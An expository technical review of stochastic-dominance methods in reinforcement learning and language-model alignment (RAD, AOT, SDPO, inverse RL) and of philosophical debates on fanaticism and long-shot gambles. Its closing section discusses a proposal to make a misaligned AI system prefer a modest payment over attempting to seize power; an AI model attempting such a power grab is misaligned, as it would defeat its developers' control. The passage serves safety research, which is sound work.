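Cen and colleagues first trained image classifiers, using the negative of the loss on each image as the outcome. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, their method reached 91.2% accuracy, compared with 91.4% for ordinary training, and lowered the average loss from 0.339 to 0.293. When the test images were reweighted, within limits, to make the loss as high as possible, their method lowered it from 0.373 to 0.322. About nine tenths of that improvement came from the lower average loss, so the test provides little evidence about trading the average against risk. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the differences were much smaller.

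The reinforcement learning test again used a cliff. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling, and the agent sometimes moved in a random direction. Cen and colleagues tuned the task so that a short, risky route and a longer, safer one had similar expected returns. Their method and REINFORCE had almost the same mean return, 0.484 and 0.479, but the policy from their method fell less often and had a lower expected shortfall at every threshold.

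This is good evidence that the method can find the safer of two policies with similar means, which is also what Martin and colleagues tested. Cen and colleagues' algorithm can do more than break ties between such policies, since it may stop at an undominated policy even if another has a much higher mean. The cliff test does not measure how often that happens or how much mean return is lost.

The third test used simulated returns on 100 stocks with frequent extreme values. Maximizing only the mean produced a portfolio with a mean return of 0.501 and a variance of 7.496. The strongest of three variance penalties reduced these to 0.128 and 0.059. Cen and colleagues conclude that their method gives a reasonable compromise without making the user tune a penalty. But the user still has to choose the interval and the starting portfolio. In the earlier example with cash and one risky asset, no share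 dominates another, because a larger share always has a higher mean and a lower worst payoff. With an interval that covers all the outcomes, the algorithm would return whatever share it started with.

*Stochastic Dominance Driven First-Order Policy Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Kaya, Kaheman and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents with several kinds of reward. Its algorithm, ORDO, also minimizes the largest dominance gap between a new policy and the current one, and stops when no policy can improve on the current one by more than $\varepsilon$. At the first order, ORDO compares the probabilities that all the rewards fall below their thresholds at once. In the aid agency example, the split plan does better on this comparison, because only the joint plan can leave the town with neither food nor medicine. ORDO's stopping condition has the same form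 as Cen and colleagues', so it too depends on which thresholds the user includes.

### Learning rewards from an expert

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards that would explain an expert's behaviour. Most methods require the expert to have at least as high a mean return as the learner under the inferred rewards. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* requires the expert's return to dominate the learner's in the first order, and penalizes violations by

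$$\int_0^1 \big( Q_\pi(p) - Q_E(p) \big)_+ \, dp,$$

where $Q_\pi$ and $Q_E$ are the quantiles of the learner's and the expert's returns. If the expert always receives 4 and the learner receives 0 or 8 with equal chance, the means are equal, but the penalty is 2.

Training alternates between updating the rewards and updating the policy. A neural network outputs a reward distribution for each state and action, and training adjusts it to reduce the penalty while staying close to a prior distribution. In theory, the policy should then be adjusted to increase the penalty, but according to the paper this is intractable, so the policy is instead trained to maximize a fixed risk measure, usually CVaR at level 0.05. Dominance is therefore used to learn the rewards but not to choose the actions. The convergence theorem shows only that the reward updates approach a point where the gradient is zero.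 It also assumes that the agent reapplies the risk measure at each step, which does not in general optimize the CVaR of the whole return.

In one test, a risk-averse expert on a 5-by-5 grid chose between a goal with a reliable reward and one with a random reward, and went to the reliable one in 9 of 10 demonstrations. The method found both goals and detected the variance at the random one, while a method that matched only means did not detect the variance. The demonstrations alone don't show that variance explains the choice, because an expert that expected a lower reward from the random goal would also avoid it. The method can attribute the choice to variance because it assumes that the expert is risk-averse. The paper acknowledges that demonstrations don't identify a unique reward.

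A larger test used simulated robots with random penalties for unsafe movement. In the HalfCheetah task, for instance, the robot had a 10% chance of a 70-point penalty at each step in which it ran too fast. Each learner received 10 demonstrations from a risk-averse expert.

| Average return | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance penalty | 3,469 | 886 | 1,526 |
| Copying the expert's actions | 2,828 | 346 | 1,321 |
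| Expert | 3,540 | 892 | 1,478 |

A further experiment isolated the effect of the dominance penalty by replacing it with mean matching. On a version of HalfCheetah with skewed random rewards, this reduced performance from 1.00 to 0.22, on a scale where 0 is the worst variant tested and 1 the best. This is much stronger evidence for dominance than the cliff tests, although the task was to infer an expert's rewards, not to choose actions when the rewards are known.

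In *Imitation Beyond Expectation Using Pluralistic Stochastic Dominance*, Farajzadeh, Saeed and colleagues (2025) aim for dominance over the demonstrations across a range of reward functions, rather than under a single inferred reward. They train the learner by using optimal transport to match its behaviour to individual demonstrations. This encourages it to reproduce the different ways in which people did the task, whereas a learner that only has to match their average performance may settle on one.

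## Requiring a learned policy to dominate a reference policy

Learning from an expert requires demonstrations, but an organization that already runs a policy can use that policy's results as the benchmark and require any new policy to dominate them. This reference policy always satisfies the constraint, so training can start from it without first searching for a feasible solution. The organization can also sample as many results from the reference policy as its resources allow, whereas an investor has only one history of an index.

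Dominance is transitive, so if each policy in a series dominates the one before it, the last policy dominates the first, however long the series is. But errors accumulate across updates. If each update may raise the expected shortfall at some threshold by 0.01, a hundred updates may raise it by 1.

The organization also has to decide whether to replace the reference after each update. Suppose each policy has two equally likely returns: 0 or 6 for the first policy, 1 or 9 for an update, and 0.5 or 11 for a later candidate. The candidate dominates the first policy, and its mean of 5.75 is higher than the update's 5, but it does not dominate the update because its worst return is lower. It therefore satisfies the constraint if the reference is still the first policy, but not if the update has replaced it, as happens in the algorithms of Cen and colleagues and of Kaya and colleagues. Replacing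 the reference protects the improvements already made but leaves fewer policies to choose from at the next update.

Safe policy improvement also compares a new policy with an old one, but by mean return. It seeks a policy whose mean return is, with high probability, at most a small amount $\zeta$ below the baseline's (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026, *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*). A well-known algorithm, SPIBB, changes the policy only where the recorded data contain enough examples and copies the baseline elsewhere. This protects against errors from sparse data but not against risk. With ample data, the criterion would permit a switch from a certain 4 to the 1-in-1,000 chance of 6,000. Galesloot and colleagues also point out that SPIBB assumes the baseline is safe and guarantees nothing about actual safety. A dominance constraint has the same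 weakness, since the new policy may do as much harm as the reference.

Limits on mean cost leave out risk in the same way. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) shows a policy whose mean cost per episode is within budget but whose worst 10% of episodes exceed it on average. The paper also tests whether training can control these episodes. In its four navigation tasks, safe episodes either earned little reward or occurred too rarely to lower the cost of the worst 10%. In such tasks, any constraint on the worst costs will probably sacrifice reward.

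### RAD: comparing the costs of a language model's responses

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* uses a reference policy to fine-tune a language model. The reference policy is a model that has learned from examples to follow instructions but has not been trained on human preferences. Yaswanth Chittepu and three colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst call their method Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). It modifies Safe RLHF, a 2023 method for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

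Two further models score its responses. A reward model predicts which of two responses to a prompt people find more helpful, and a cost model predicts which they find more harmful. Each gives a response a single number. The difference between two numbers determines the predicted probability that people pick one response over the other. Both methods maximize the mean reward. In place of Safe RLHF's limit on the mean cost, RAD uses the following steps:

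1. Sample responses to a batch of prompts, score them with the cost model, and compute the cost quantiles $q_1 \le \dots \le q_N$. Do the same for the reference policy to get $r_1 \le \dots \le r_N$.
2. Average the amounts by which the new policy's quantiles improve on the reference's, counting zero where they are worse:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N (r_i - q_i)_+.$$

3. Raise a multiplier $\lambda$ if $L$ is below a required level $\kappa$, and lower it if $L$ is above.
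4. Adjust the policy to increase the mean reward plus $\lambda L$, minus a penalty for moving far from the reference policy's probabilities.

The last step is the difficult one, because $L$ depends on the policy only through sampled quantiles. Chittepu and colleagues first rewrite $L$ as an optimal transport problem. A pairing matches each new cost $x$ with a reference cost $y$ and gives the pair a penalty of $(y - x)_+$. $L$ is the lowest average penalty over all pairings. For example, if the reference costs are 0 and 10 and the new costs are −4 and 12, pairing them in order of size gives penalties of 4 and 0, an average of 2. The opposite pairing gives an average of 7, so $L$ is 2.

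The best pairing can change abruptly when a cost moves slightly. RAD therefore solves a smoothed problem, which lets each cost split its probability among several partners and slightly favours spreading it out. To solve this problem, the Sinkhorn algorithm starts from a table with entries $e^{-C_{ij}/\chi}$, where $C_{ij}$ is the penalty for pairing $q_i$ with $r_j$ and $\chi$ is a small smoothing parameter, here 0.01. It then rescales the rows and columns in turn until each sums to $1/N$. Every step is a multiplication or a division, so standard software can calculate how the result changes with each $q_i$.

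It remains to work out how each quantile responds to the policy. The exact formula divides by the probability density of costs at that quantile, which is unknown, so RAD omits the density. The resulting update treats a response $y$ with cost $c(y)$ as if its reward were

$$\tilde r(y) + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^N g_i \, \mathbf{1}\big(c(y) \le q_i\big), \qquad g_i = -\frac{\partial L}{\partial q_i},$$

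where $\tilde r$ is the reward after the penalty for moving away from the reference, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. REINFORCE then makes responses with a higher total more likely. Omitting the density matters most for rare, high costs. If the density at the 99th percentile is a tenth of the density at the median, the exact formula would give the 99th percentile ten times as much weight, relative to the median, as RAD does.

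The user can multiply each quantile's improvement by a weight $w$ to target a particular spectral risk measure. For example, equal weights target the mean cost, and weights on only the top tenth of costs target the CVaR of the worst 10% of responses.

### Safer responses from most variants

Chittepu and colleagues trained the small open model Qwen2.5-3B on preferences from the BeaverTails dataset, with three random seeds per variant. They set $\kappa = 10$, and since the reference policy's mean cost was about 0, they gave Safe RLHF a mean cost limit of −10. On the BeaverTails test prompts, the cost model itself classified 55% of the reference policy's responses and 93% of Safe RLHF's as safe.

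HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful responses, provided a more independent test. None of its prompts appeared in training, and GPT-4o-mini judged which of two responses was less harmful.

| Quantile weights in RAD | Safe responses | HarmBench wins and losses against Safe RLHF | Helpfulness compared with Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38.0%, 39.8% | similar |
| Around the 90th percentile | 88% | 39.6%, 31.8% | lower |
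| Top tenth only (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6%, 24.9% | lower |
| Linear | 94% | 34.2%, 28.9% | lower |
| Wang | 96% | 24.7%, 25.5% | similar |
| Power | 96% | 30.4%, 20.7% | similar |
| Exponential | 96% | 28.0%, 19.9% | similar |

(The remaining HarmBench comparisons were ties. Linear, Wang, power and exponential weights all rise with the cost quantile.)

Five of the seven variants produced a larger share of safe responses than Safe RLHF, and five won more HarmBench comparisons than they lost. The variant with weights around the 90th percentile had the lowest share of safe responses but a lead of almost 8 points on HarmBench. Results also varied between seeds. The CVaR variant's wins, for instance, had a standard deviation of 7.8 points, twice its lead. The evidence is strongest for the power weights, which had a lead of almost 10 points, standard deviations of 2 to 3 points, and no apparent loss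 of helpfulness.

The weights' effect on the intended part of the distribution is clearest in the CVaR variant. Its mean cost was higher than Safe RLHF's, but the average cost of its worst tenth of responses was lower. It also produced the largest share of safe responses, though it was somewhat less helpful.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement over Safe RLHF comes from comparing distributions. RAD also used a different training algorithm, which needs no separate network to predict returns and ran on two GPUs instead of four. With equal weights, RAD is closest to a limit on the mean, and it did about as well as Safe RLHF. The better results came from variants that emphasize high costs. A direct limit on CVaR or another spectral measure would also emphasize high costs, but the comparison did not include one.

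### A policy can pass with a much worse tail

RAD's constraint, $L \ge \kappa$, does not require dominance, because $L$ totals the improvements across quantiles and counts quantiles that got worse as zero. Suppose a new policy's costs are 20 lower than the reference's at half of the quantiles, the same at the next 49%, and 5,000 higher in the worst 1%. Then $L = 0.5 \times 20 = 10$, so the policy satisfies the constraint with $\kappa = 10$ although its mean cost is 40 higher, and it would still do so however high its costs in the worst 1% became.

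Safe RLHF's limit on the mean would reject this policy. With equal weights, in fact, RAD's constraint is the weaker of the two. Let $L'$ be the average amount by which quantiles got worse, the reverse violation. Then

$$E[C_{\text{ref}}] - E[C_{\text{new}}] = L - L',$$

where $C$ is the cost of a response. A policy that lowers the mean cost by 10 must have $L \ge 10$, so every policy that meets Safe RLHF's limit also meets RAD's, but not the other way round. The same identity holds for any weights if a spectral risk measure replaces the mean. With CVaR weights, a policy whose costs are 20 lower between the 90th and 95th percentiles passes, whatever happens in the worst 5%.

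Chittepu and colleagues prove the identity and note that, as a result, the constraint guarantees an improvement of $\kappa$ in the risk measure only if reverse violations vanish. They say that in practice these violations shrink during training and typically approach zero, but readers cannot check this because the results give only the difference $L - L'$.

The update rule gives little reason to expect this. Apart from the slight smoothing, $g_i$ is $1/N$ for a quantile already better than the reference's and zero for one that is worse. In the example, a response whose cost is 1,000 above the reference's worst and one whose cost is 5,000 above it both receive no bonus. Training still favours lower-cost responses over both, but it doesn't favour the first over the second.

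Under this constraint, the user also loses the main convenience of a reference policy, which is knowing that at least one policy passes. The reference has $L = 0$ when compared with itself, so it fails for every positive $\kappa$. Setting $\kappa = 0$ would not help, because then every policy passes.

Limiting the reverse violation instead would solve both problems:

$$L' = \int_0^1 \big(Q_{C_{\text{new}}}(p) - Q_{C_{\text{ref}}}(p)\big)_+ \, dp \le \varepsilon.$$

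With $\varepsilon = 0$ this is exactly first-order dominance for costs, and the reference policy satisfies it. The user can still require improvement by separately limiting the mean cost. As in the security-budget problem, a positive tolerance weakens the protection against rare bad outcomes. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the average cost in the worst 1% of outcomes may rise by 10. Limiting the increase at each quantile would prevent this for quantiles that the samples can estimate, but not for harms too rare to appear in a batch.

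Unlike comparisons of the mean or CVaR, first-order dominance depends only on the order of the costs, so applying an increasing function to them doesn't change the result. This is useful because the cost model learns from people's choices between responses, which show that one response is worse than another but not how much more harm it does. However, $L$, $\kappa$ and $\varepsilon$ all depend on the cost scale.

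Even exact dominance would not prevent harm from moving from one kind of prompt to another. Suppose half the prompts are medical and half legal, and the reference policy has a cost of 0 on medical prompts and 10 on legal ones. A new policy with a cost of 9 on medical prompts and 0 on legal ones dominates it. If 90% of the prompts in deployment are medical, the new policy's mean cost is 8.1, against 1 for the reference. A separate constraint for each kind of prompt would rule this out. It would also reduce the need to compare costs across prompts, a comparison that can't be made directly from people's choices between two responses to the same prompt.

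A designer who mainly wants to prevent bad responses could also use a method that needs no reference distribution. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one, first published in 2024, that maximizes the average reward over the worst $\alpha$ share of responses. This method accounts for the size of the worst failures, which RAD's constraint may not do. But like any single CVaR criterion, it allows the new model to be worse than the existing one at other values of $\alpha$.

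### AOT: dominance between probability ratios

An earlier method also used first-order dominance and optimal transport, but with a different outcome. Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport*, modified direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. For each prompt, DPO tries to raise the probability of the response that people chose, relative to the one they rejected, above what the reference model gives. Their version, AOT, asks for this only in distribution, and comes in two forms:

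| Data | What must dominate | What it must dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen and rejected responses to the same prompts | $\log \frac{\pi(\text{chosen})}{\pi(\text{rejected})}$ under the new model | the same quantity under the reference model |
| Separate collections of chosen and rejected responses | $\log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$ on chosen responses | the same quantity on rejected responses |

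Separate collections are common in practice, for example when users rate single responses. DPO cannot use them because it needs pairs.

To train the model, AOT sorts both lists of ratios and compares those of equal rank:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n h\big(u_{(i)} - v_{(i)}\big), \qquad \text{for example } h(z) = (\beta - z)_+^2.$$

Here $u_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest of the ratios that should dominate, $v_{(i)}$ is its counterpart, and $\beta$ is a margin. Training minimizes this sum. Differences above $\beta$ add nothing, and large violations add the most because the function squares them. RAD's sum instead adds up improvements and ignores violations. A change that made the worst 1% of ratios much lower would account for most of AOT's loss, but the corresponding change in costs would not affect RAD's constraint.

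Comparing sorted lists also allows the new model to do worse than the reference model on individual prompts. Suppose the reference model's log ratio is −1 on one prompt and 2 on another, and the new model's log ratios on the same prompts are 3 and 0. The new model's sorted ratios, 0 and 3, dominate −1 and 2, even though it is worse than the reference model at distinguishing the two responses to the second prompt. Under DPO, the second prompt would count as a failure.

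On a test set, AOT separated the ratios of chosen and rejected responses more widely than DPO did. When the paper appeared, a Merlinite 7B model trained with AOT was among the highest-scoring models of its size on AlpacaEval, an automatic test of instruction following. These results show that the loss is practical, but the dominance in AOT concerns the probabilities a model assigns to a fixed set of responses, so it doesn't imply that the responses the model generates are better or less harmful than the reference model's.

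### Dominance for several demonstrators or users

AOT and RAD use one score or ratio to represent everyone's preferences. The pluralistic imitation method of Farajzadeh and colleagues aims to dominate a set of demonstrations, rather than a reference policy, under every reward function in a range. One way to guarantee this is to pair each of the imitator's attempts with a different demonstration that it equals or beats under every reward function in the range. If some people demonstrate the fastest route and others the safest, an imitator that always takes the fastest route does not dominate the demonstrations, because it does worse than the safest ones under a reward for safety.

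*Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization* (Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, applies the idea to several users who rank a policy's outputs. The method, SDPO, requires the new policy to dominate the initial one for every user, meaning that its expected reward is at least as high under every reward function that agrees with that user's ranking. SDPO therefore doesn't need to estimate how much anyone likes an output.

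SDPO relies on the rule that if every user ranks output $y'$ at least as high as $y$, moving probability from $y$ to $y'$ preserves dominance for all of them. Suppose a policy produces outputs $A$, $B$ and $C$ equally often, one user ranks them $A$, $B$, $C$, and another ranks them $B$, $A$, $C$. Both rank $C$ last, so its probability can move to $A$ or $B$. Probability can't move between $A$ and $B$, because a move in either direction would be worse for one of the users. A method that maximizes average satisfaction might produce only $A$ if most users preferred it, and the others would then never get their favourite, $B$.

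In each batch, SDPO takes the users in random order and moves probability to each user's favourite output from outputs that every user ranks below it. It then trains the policy toward the resulting distribution. The order is random so that the same user doesn't always get the available probability first.

Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues tested SDPO on a simulated robot that moves from a start to a goal. Two users preferred short paths, but one also wanted to avoid certain regions. The initial policy imitated demonstrations that reflected both preferences. They compared SDPO with self-play preference optimization (SPO), which learns from pairwise comparisons, and with a method that received the users' true rewards and maximized a weighted combination of them.

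| Method | Change in reward, user 1 | Change in reward, user 2 | Change under an equal mix of rewards | Dominance, user 1 | Dominance, user 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards, combined | +0.84 | −0.40 | +0.55 | 79.0% | 36.4% |
| SPO | +1.80 | −0.22 | +1.77 | 100% | 41.0% |
| SDPO | +0.62 | +0.44 | +1.09 | 100% | 98.8% |

(The changes are in standard deviations of the initial policy's reward. To measure dominance, the researchers took 100 paths from each policy and counted how many could form pairs in which the user prefers the new path.)

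Only SDPO improved the results for both users. Protecting the second user reduced the gain under the equal mix of rewards, which was 1.09 for SDPO and 1.77 for SPO. The method with the true rewards did worse than SDPO even on the mix, which suggests that its training was far from optimal and makes it a weak baseline. SDPO's dominance for the second user was not quite complete, because the trained policy only approximates the distribution that satisfies the rule.

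With more users, the rule leaves less room for improvement. If ten users ranked outputs independently and at random, they would all agree about a given pair one time in 512. Real users agree far more often, especially about very bad outputs. But if any two users have opposite rankings, no change is allowed, because any shift of probability that helps one hurts the other.

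## Does a dominance constraint stop an agent from chasing tiny chances of huge gains?

A dominance constraint limits how much an agent can risk on a long shot, but an agent that maximizes its mean will risk as much as the constraint allows. Suppose an agent divides one unit between a safe activity and a long shot. The safe activity returns 1.1 per unit. The long shot pays a billion per unit with a probability of one in a million, and nothing otherwise. If the agent stakes a share $s$ on the long shot, it ends with $1.1(1-s)$ in all but one case in a million, and its mean is

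$$1.1(1-s) + 1{,}000s = 1.1 + 998.9s.$$

Without a constraint, the agent stakes everything and almost always ends with nothing.

If the agent's outcome must dominate a fixed amount, then under either order of dominance the agent must always end with at least that amount. It chooses the largest stake that meets this condition.

| Benchmark | Stake | Payoff if the long shot fails | Payoff if it succeeds | Mean |
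|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 billion | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 6/11 | 0.5 | 545 million | 546 |
| 1 | 1/11 | 1 | 91 million | 91.9 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | no stake | 1.1 |

With a benchmark of 1, the agent gives up the whole 10% return on the safe activity to gamble. Over 1,000 independent rounds, it would give up 100 units for a 0.1% chance of winning at least once.

A random benchmark has a similar effect. If the benchmark pays 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance, SSD requires the agent's ordinary payoff to be almost exactly 1, the benchmark's mean. The agent's expected shortfall below 1.5 can't exceed the benchmark's, and the rare win hardly reduces it, so the ordinary payoff has to be high enough to meet this limit. The stake is again about 1/11. A first-order constraint would have no solution here, because the benchmark pays 1.5 half the time and the agent can almost never reach that.

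### Why the agent gambles its whole surplus

The duality theorem explains this pattern, because the combined utility still rises with slope 1 above the benchmark's range. Moving a unit from the safe activity to the long shot gives up 1.1 and brings in 1,000 on average, or about 909 times as much. With a benchmark of 1, the agent therefore gambles everything it has above 1, but it stops there because the combined utility has a slope of at least 909 below that point.

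The stake stays at 1/11 if the prize rises to a trillion. It also stays at 1/11 if the probability falls to 1 in $10^{100}$, as long as the prize exceeds $1.1 \times 10^{100}$. Its size depends only on the gap between the safe return and the benchmark.

This agent refuses a gamble, however large the prize, if failure would leave it below the benchmark. But when failure would leave it at the benchmark, the agent prefers even the tiniest chance of a large enough prize to a certain 1.1. Wilkinson intends the definition of fanaticism to hold wherever we place zero on the scale of value, so the agent is not fanatical by that definition. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney, 2023) defines a narrow form of anti-fanaticism that requires an agent to refuse such gambles for only some pairs of outcomes. The agent's refusals to gamble for huge gains meet that definition, even though it gambles its entire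 surplus.

### Replacing the mean

A different objective can remove the attraction of the long shot. One candidate is the mean of a bounded utility function such as

$$u(x) = 1 - e^{-\alpha x},$$

which never exceeds 1, however large the outcome. The agent raises its stake until the next small increase would cost as much utility in the ordinary case as it adds in the rare one. This happens when $e^{\alpha \cdot 10^9 s} \approx 909$, so the best stake is about $6.8/(10^9\alpha)$, or 1 if that is smaller.

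| Objective | Stake without a constraint | Stake with a benchmark of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1/11 |
| Bounded utility, $\alpha = 0.01$ | 0.0000007 | 0.0000007 |
| Bounded utility, $\alpha = 10^{-9}$ | 1 | 1/11 |
| Median | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR at level 0.99 | 0 | 0 |

With $\alpha = 0.01$, the agent buys a one-in-a-million chance of about 680 units. If the prize were a trillion units per unit staked, it would stake even less, because a smaller stake would win so much that further units would add little utility. The constraint adds nothing in this case, but it matters if the designer misjudges the scale and sets $\alpha$ below about $7.5 \times 10^{-8}$, because the utility function is then nearly linear over too wide a range.

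The median and CVaR objectives both ignore the long shot, but they differ in ordinary cases. Suppose the agent can have 1.1 for certain, or 100 with probability 0.4 and 1 otherwise. An agent that maximizes the median takes the 1.1, which few people would consider sensible. An agent that maximizes CVaR at level 0.99 leaves out only the best 1% of outcomes, so it values the gamble at about 40 and accepts it. The level determines which chances the agent ignores. At 0.99, the agent refuses a 1% chance of any prize, however large, but accepts a 2% chance if the prize is large enough.

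These two objectives already stop the agent from chasing huge gains, so the constraint mainly stops it from accepting rare disasters in return for ordinary gains. For example, an option that loses 1,000 once in 10,000 times and pays 2 otherwise has a median of 2 and a CVaR of 1.9 at level 0.99. Both objectives therefore rank it above a certain 1.1, but a benchmark of 1 rules it out.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* trains one language model for a range of CVaR levels, so a user can make the model more or less cautious by changing the level, without retraining. The user would still have to decide which level suits the task.

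### When the outcome is the total value in the world

So far the constraint has applied to the agent's own results. If it applies to a total that includes things the agent does not affect, it can permit much larger gambles. The reason comes from *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2020), which uses dominance as a complete decision rule, without a benchmark or an objective. Under this rule, an option is permissible unless another available option first-order dominates it.

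On its own, the rule is too weak to exclude any stake in the example, because a larger stake always means a lower ordinary payoff and a higher prize. But Tarsney argues that an agent who cares about the total value in the world is also uncertain about how much value exists elsewhere. Adding this uncertainty to every option can make one option dominate another.

Suppose a gamble is equally likely to save two lives or cause one death, and the alternative is to do nothing. For any threshold of total value, success lifts the total to at least the threshold if the background value is up to 2 units below it. Failure drops the total below the threshold if the background value is less than 1 unit above it. The first range is twice as long as the second, so if the probability density of the background value never changes by more than a factor of two within 3 units, the gamble helps more often than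 it hurts at every threshold. It therefore dominates doing nothing.

Apart from some contrived exceptions, a background with tails no thinner than exponential meets this condition if it is spread out enough. Tarsney proves that the dominance ranking approaches the ranking by expected value as such a background spreads out. This convergence is much slower for long shots. Tarsney compares two gambles with doing nothing, using a background with exponential tails and a 95% range of 1,000 lives. Each gamble has a one-half chance of causing one death.

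| Lives saved if the gamble succeeds | Probability needed for a higher mean | Probability needed for dominance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.2523 |
| 2,000 | 0.00025 | 0.0030 |

To dominate a sure gain, a long shot needs a probability of at least roughly the sure gain divided by the background's interquartile range, the width of its middle half. If the sure gain is 10 lives and the range is a billion, the minimum is about 1 in 100 million, and no prize can make a much less likely gamble dominate. Tarsney uses this limit to answer Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger promises an ever larger reward for the contents of your wallet. If the chance of getting the reward is below the limit, the rule permits you to either refuse or accept, so a designer who wants an agent to refuse needs an additional rule.

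With enough background uncertainty, a dominance constraint can allow the long shot. Suppose we add the same independent background value, with exponential tails and an interquartile range of 3 million units, to both the agent's outcome and the benchmark of 1. When the background alone falls short of a low threshold, the benchmark's extra unit makes up the difference about once in 2.2 million times, while the long shot does so once in a million times. The long shot's advantage is even larger at higher thresholds.

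Staking everything therefore satisfies even a first-order constraint on total value, and would still do so if the benchmark were 1.1. If the constraint applies only to the agent's own results, it allows a stake of at most 1/11 with the original benchmark and no stake with a benchmark of 1.1. A designer who wants to limit long shots should exclude unrelated sources of value from the outcome. If the constraint covered a company's total profit, for example, large independent fluctuations elsewhere in the company could hide the agent's gamble.

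The answer depends on the shape of the background distribution's tails. With a normal background, staking everything never passes, however wide the distribution is. Far enough below the mean, a normal density falls so steeply that most totals below a threshold are within one unit of it, so a certain gain of one unit lifts the total over the threshold far more often than the long shot does.

Tarsney argues that uncertainty about the size of the universe and the number of beings in it gives the probability distribution of total value heavy tails. Stochastic dominance may then require anyone who cares about that total to accept gambles that seem fanatical. Tarsney sees this as a reason to reconsider how we judge those gambles, since the case for obeying dominance is stronger than our intuitions about tiny probabilities.

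### Is refusing long shots a mistake?

One argument for fanaticism also uses background value. Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* combines dominance with separability, the principle that uncertainty about distant places should not affect choices that make no difference there. Suppose we can either save one life for certain or take a 1-in-1,000 chance of saving 1,001. Suppose also that a distant planet has no happy lives if our gamble would succeed, and otherwise is equally likely to have any number from 1 to 1,000.

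If we count both places, both the safe option and the gamble lead to each total from 1 to 1,001 with probability at least 0.000999. The remaining one-in-a-million probability falls on a total of 1 under the safe option and on 1,001 under the gamble, so the gamble dominates. By separability, the gamble must also be better without the distant planet. The same construction works for any smaller probability if the prize is large enough.

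A dominance constraint on the agent's own results avoids this conclusion because it excludes the planet. If the constraint covers total value, events the agent cannot affect can change which actions it allows, which violates separability. Wilkinson counts this dependence on remote events among the main objections to rejecting fanaticism. But Kosonen points out that separability contradicts dominance when extended to gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes, which casts doubt on the restricted version used in the argument.

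Another argument proceeds by small steps. Most people would accept a slightly lower chance of success in return for a vastly larger prize. In Kosonen's example, a person has one year to live, and the devil offers to replace it with a 0.999 probability of ten years. Each further offer multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the chance of surviving is below 1 in $10^{21}$. Anyone who accepts every trade, and whose preferences are transitive, must prefer that final gamble to the certain year. Wilkinson concedes that an opponent can reject one of the trades. An agent with a bounded utility function does this, because at some point ten times as many years add too little utility to make up for the lost probability.

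Wilkinson also doubts the intuition against fanaticism, since people often treat small probabilities as zero. In one study, many respondents thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. Even very unlikely gambles can succeed if enough agents take them.

Suppose a million copies of our agent each stake 1/11 of their money on independent long shots. There is a 63% chance that at least one wins, which leaves the group with more than 80 times as much as if all had played safe. If none wins, the group has about 9% less than it would have had by playing safe. This is hardly reckless for a group that shares its winnings. But the calculation assumes the copies' estimates are right. If they all mistakenly believe the long shots can pay off, every copy loses its 10% return and none wins.

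Tarsney (2023) argues that thoroughly rejecting fanaticism leads to cyclic preferences. According to an online *Summary* of the paper, the principle it argues against is that some sure improvement to every outcome is better than some small shift of probability from a bad outcome to a good one, however far apart the two outcomes are. Suppose an agent prefers a sure gain of 1 unit to any shift of 0.1%. It starts with 10,000 units for certain and accepts a series of trades, each of which adds 1 unit to every outcome and moves 0.1% of the probability from the good outcome to one that began at 0. After 1,000 trades, the agent has 1,000 units for certain, so it is worse off than when it started even though it preferred every trade.

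Our constrained agent does not have this problem, because it ranks all acceptable options by their means. Each trade adds 1 unit but loses about 10 on average, so the agent would refuse the first one. It avoids the cycle only because it is still willing to make sacrifices for tiny shifts of probability above the benchmark.

A bounded utility function avoids the cycle in a similar way. With $\alpha = 0.01$ per dollar, an agent almost certain to end with 10,000 dollars would rather remove a one-in-a-billion chance of ending with nothing than receive another 100 dollars for certain. Tarsney concludes that bounded utility is anti-fanatical only in simple choices between a sure thing and a long shot, and that most practical choices involve small changes to intermediate probabilities. Tarsney recommends allowing incomplete preferences, which rank neither the sure gain nor the gamble above the other.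 A trained agent must still act in such cases, so its designer would need a further rule.

### Training agents to avoid risk

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes training AI systems to have a bounded utility function for the resources they control, such as money and computing power. The aim is for a misaligned system, one with goals its developers did not intend, to prefer a modest payment to an attempt to seize power. In the paper's running example, a system with the utility function above and $\alpha = 0.01$ per dollar would prefer a 51% chance of 394 dollars to a 50% chance of controlling the universe.

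A dominance constraint can also rule out the attempt to seize power. If the benchmark is the 51% chance of payment, its expected shortfall below a small threshold $\eta$ is $0.49\eta$, while that of the attempt is $0.5\eta$, so the attempt fails the constraint however large the prize. But if the system could keep its payment after a failed attempt, the constraint would no longer prevent the attempt, and a mean objective would favour it. The bounded utility function, by contrast, would make the attempt worth very little to a system confident of being paid.

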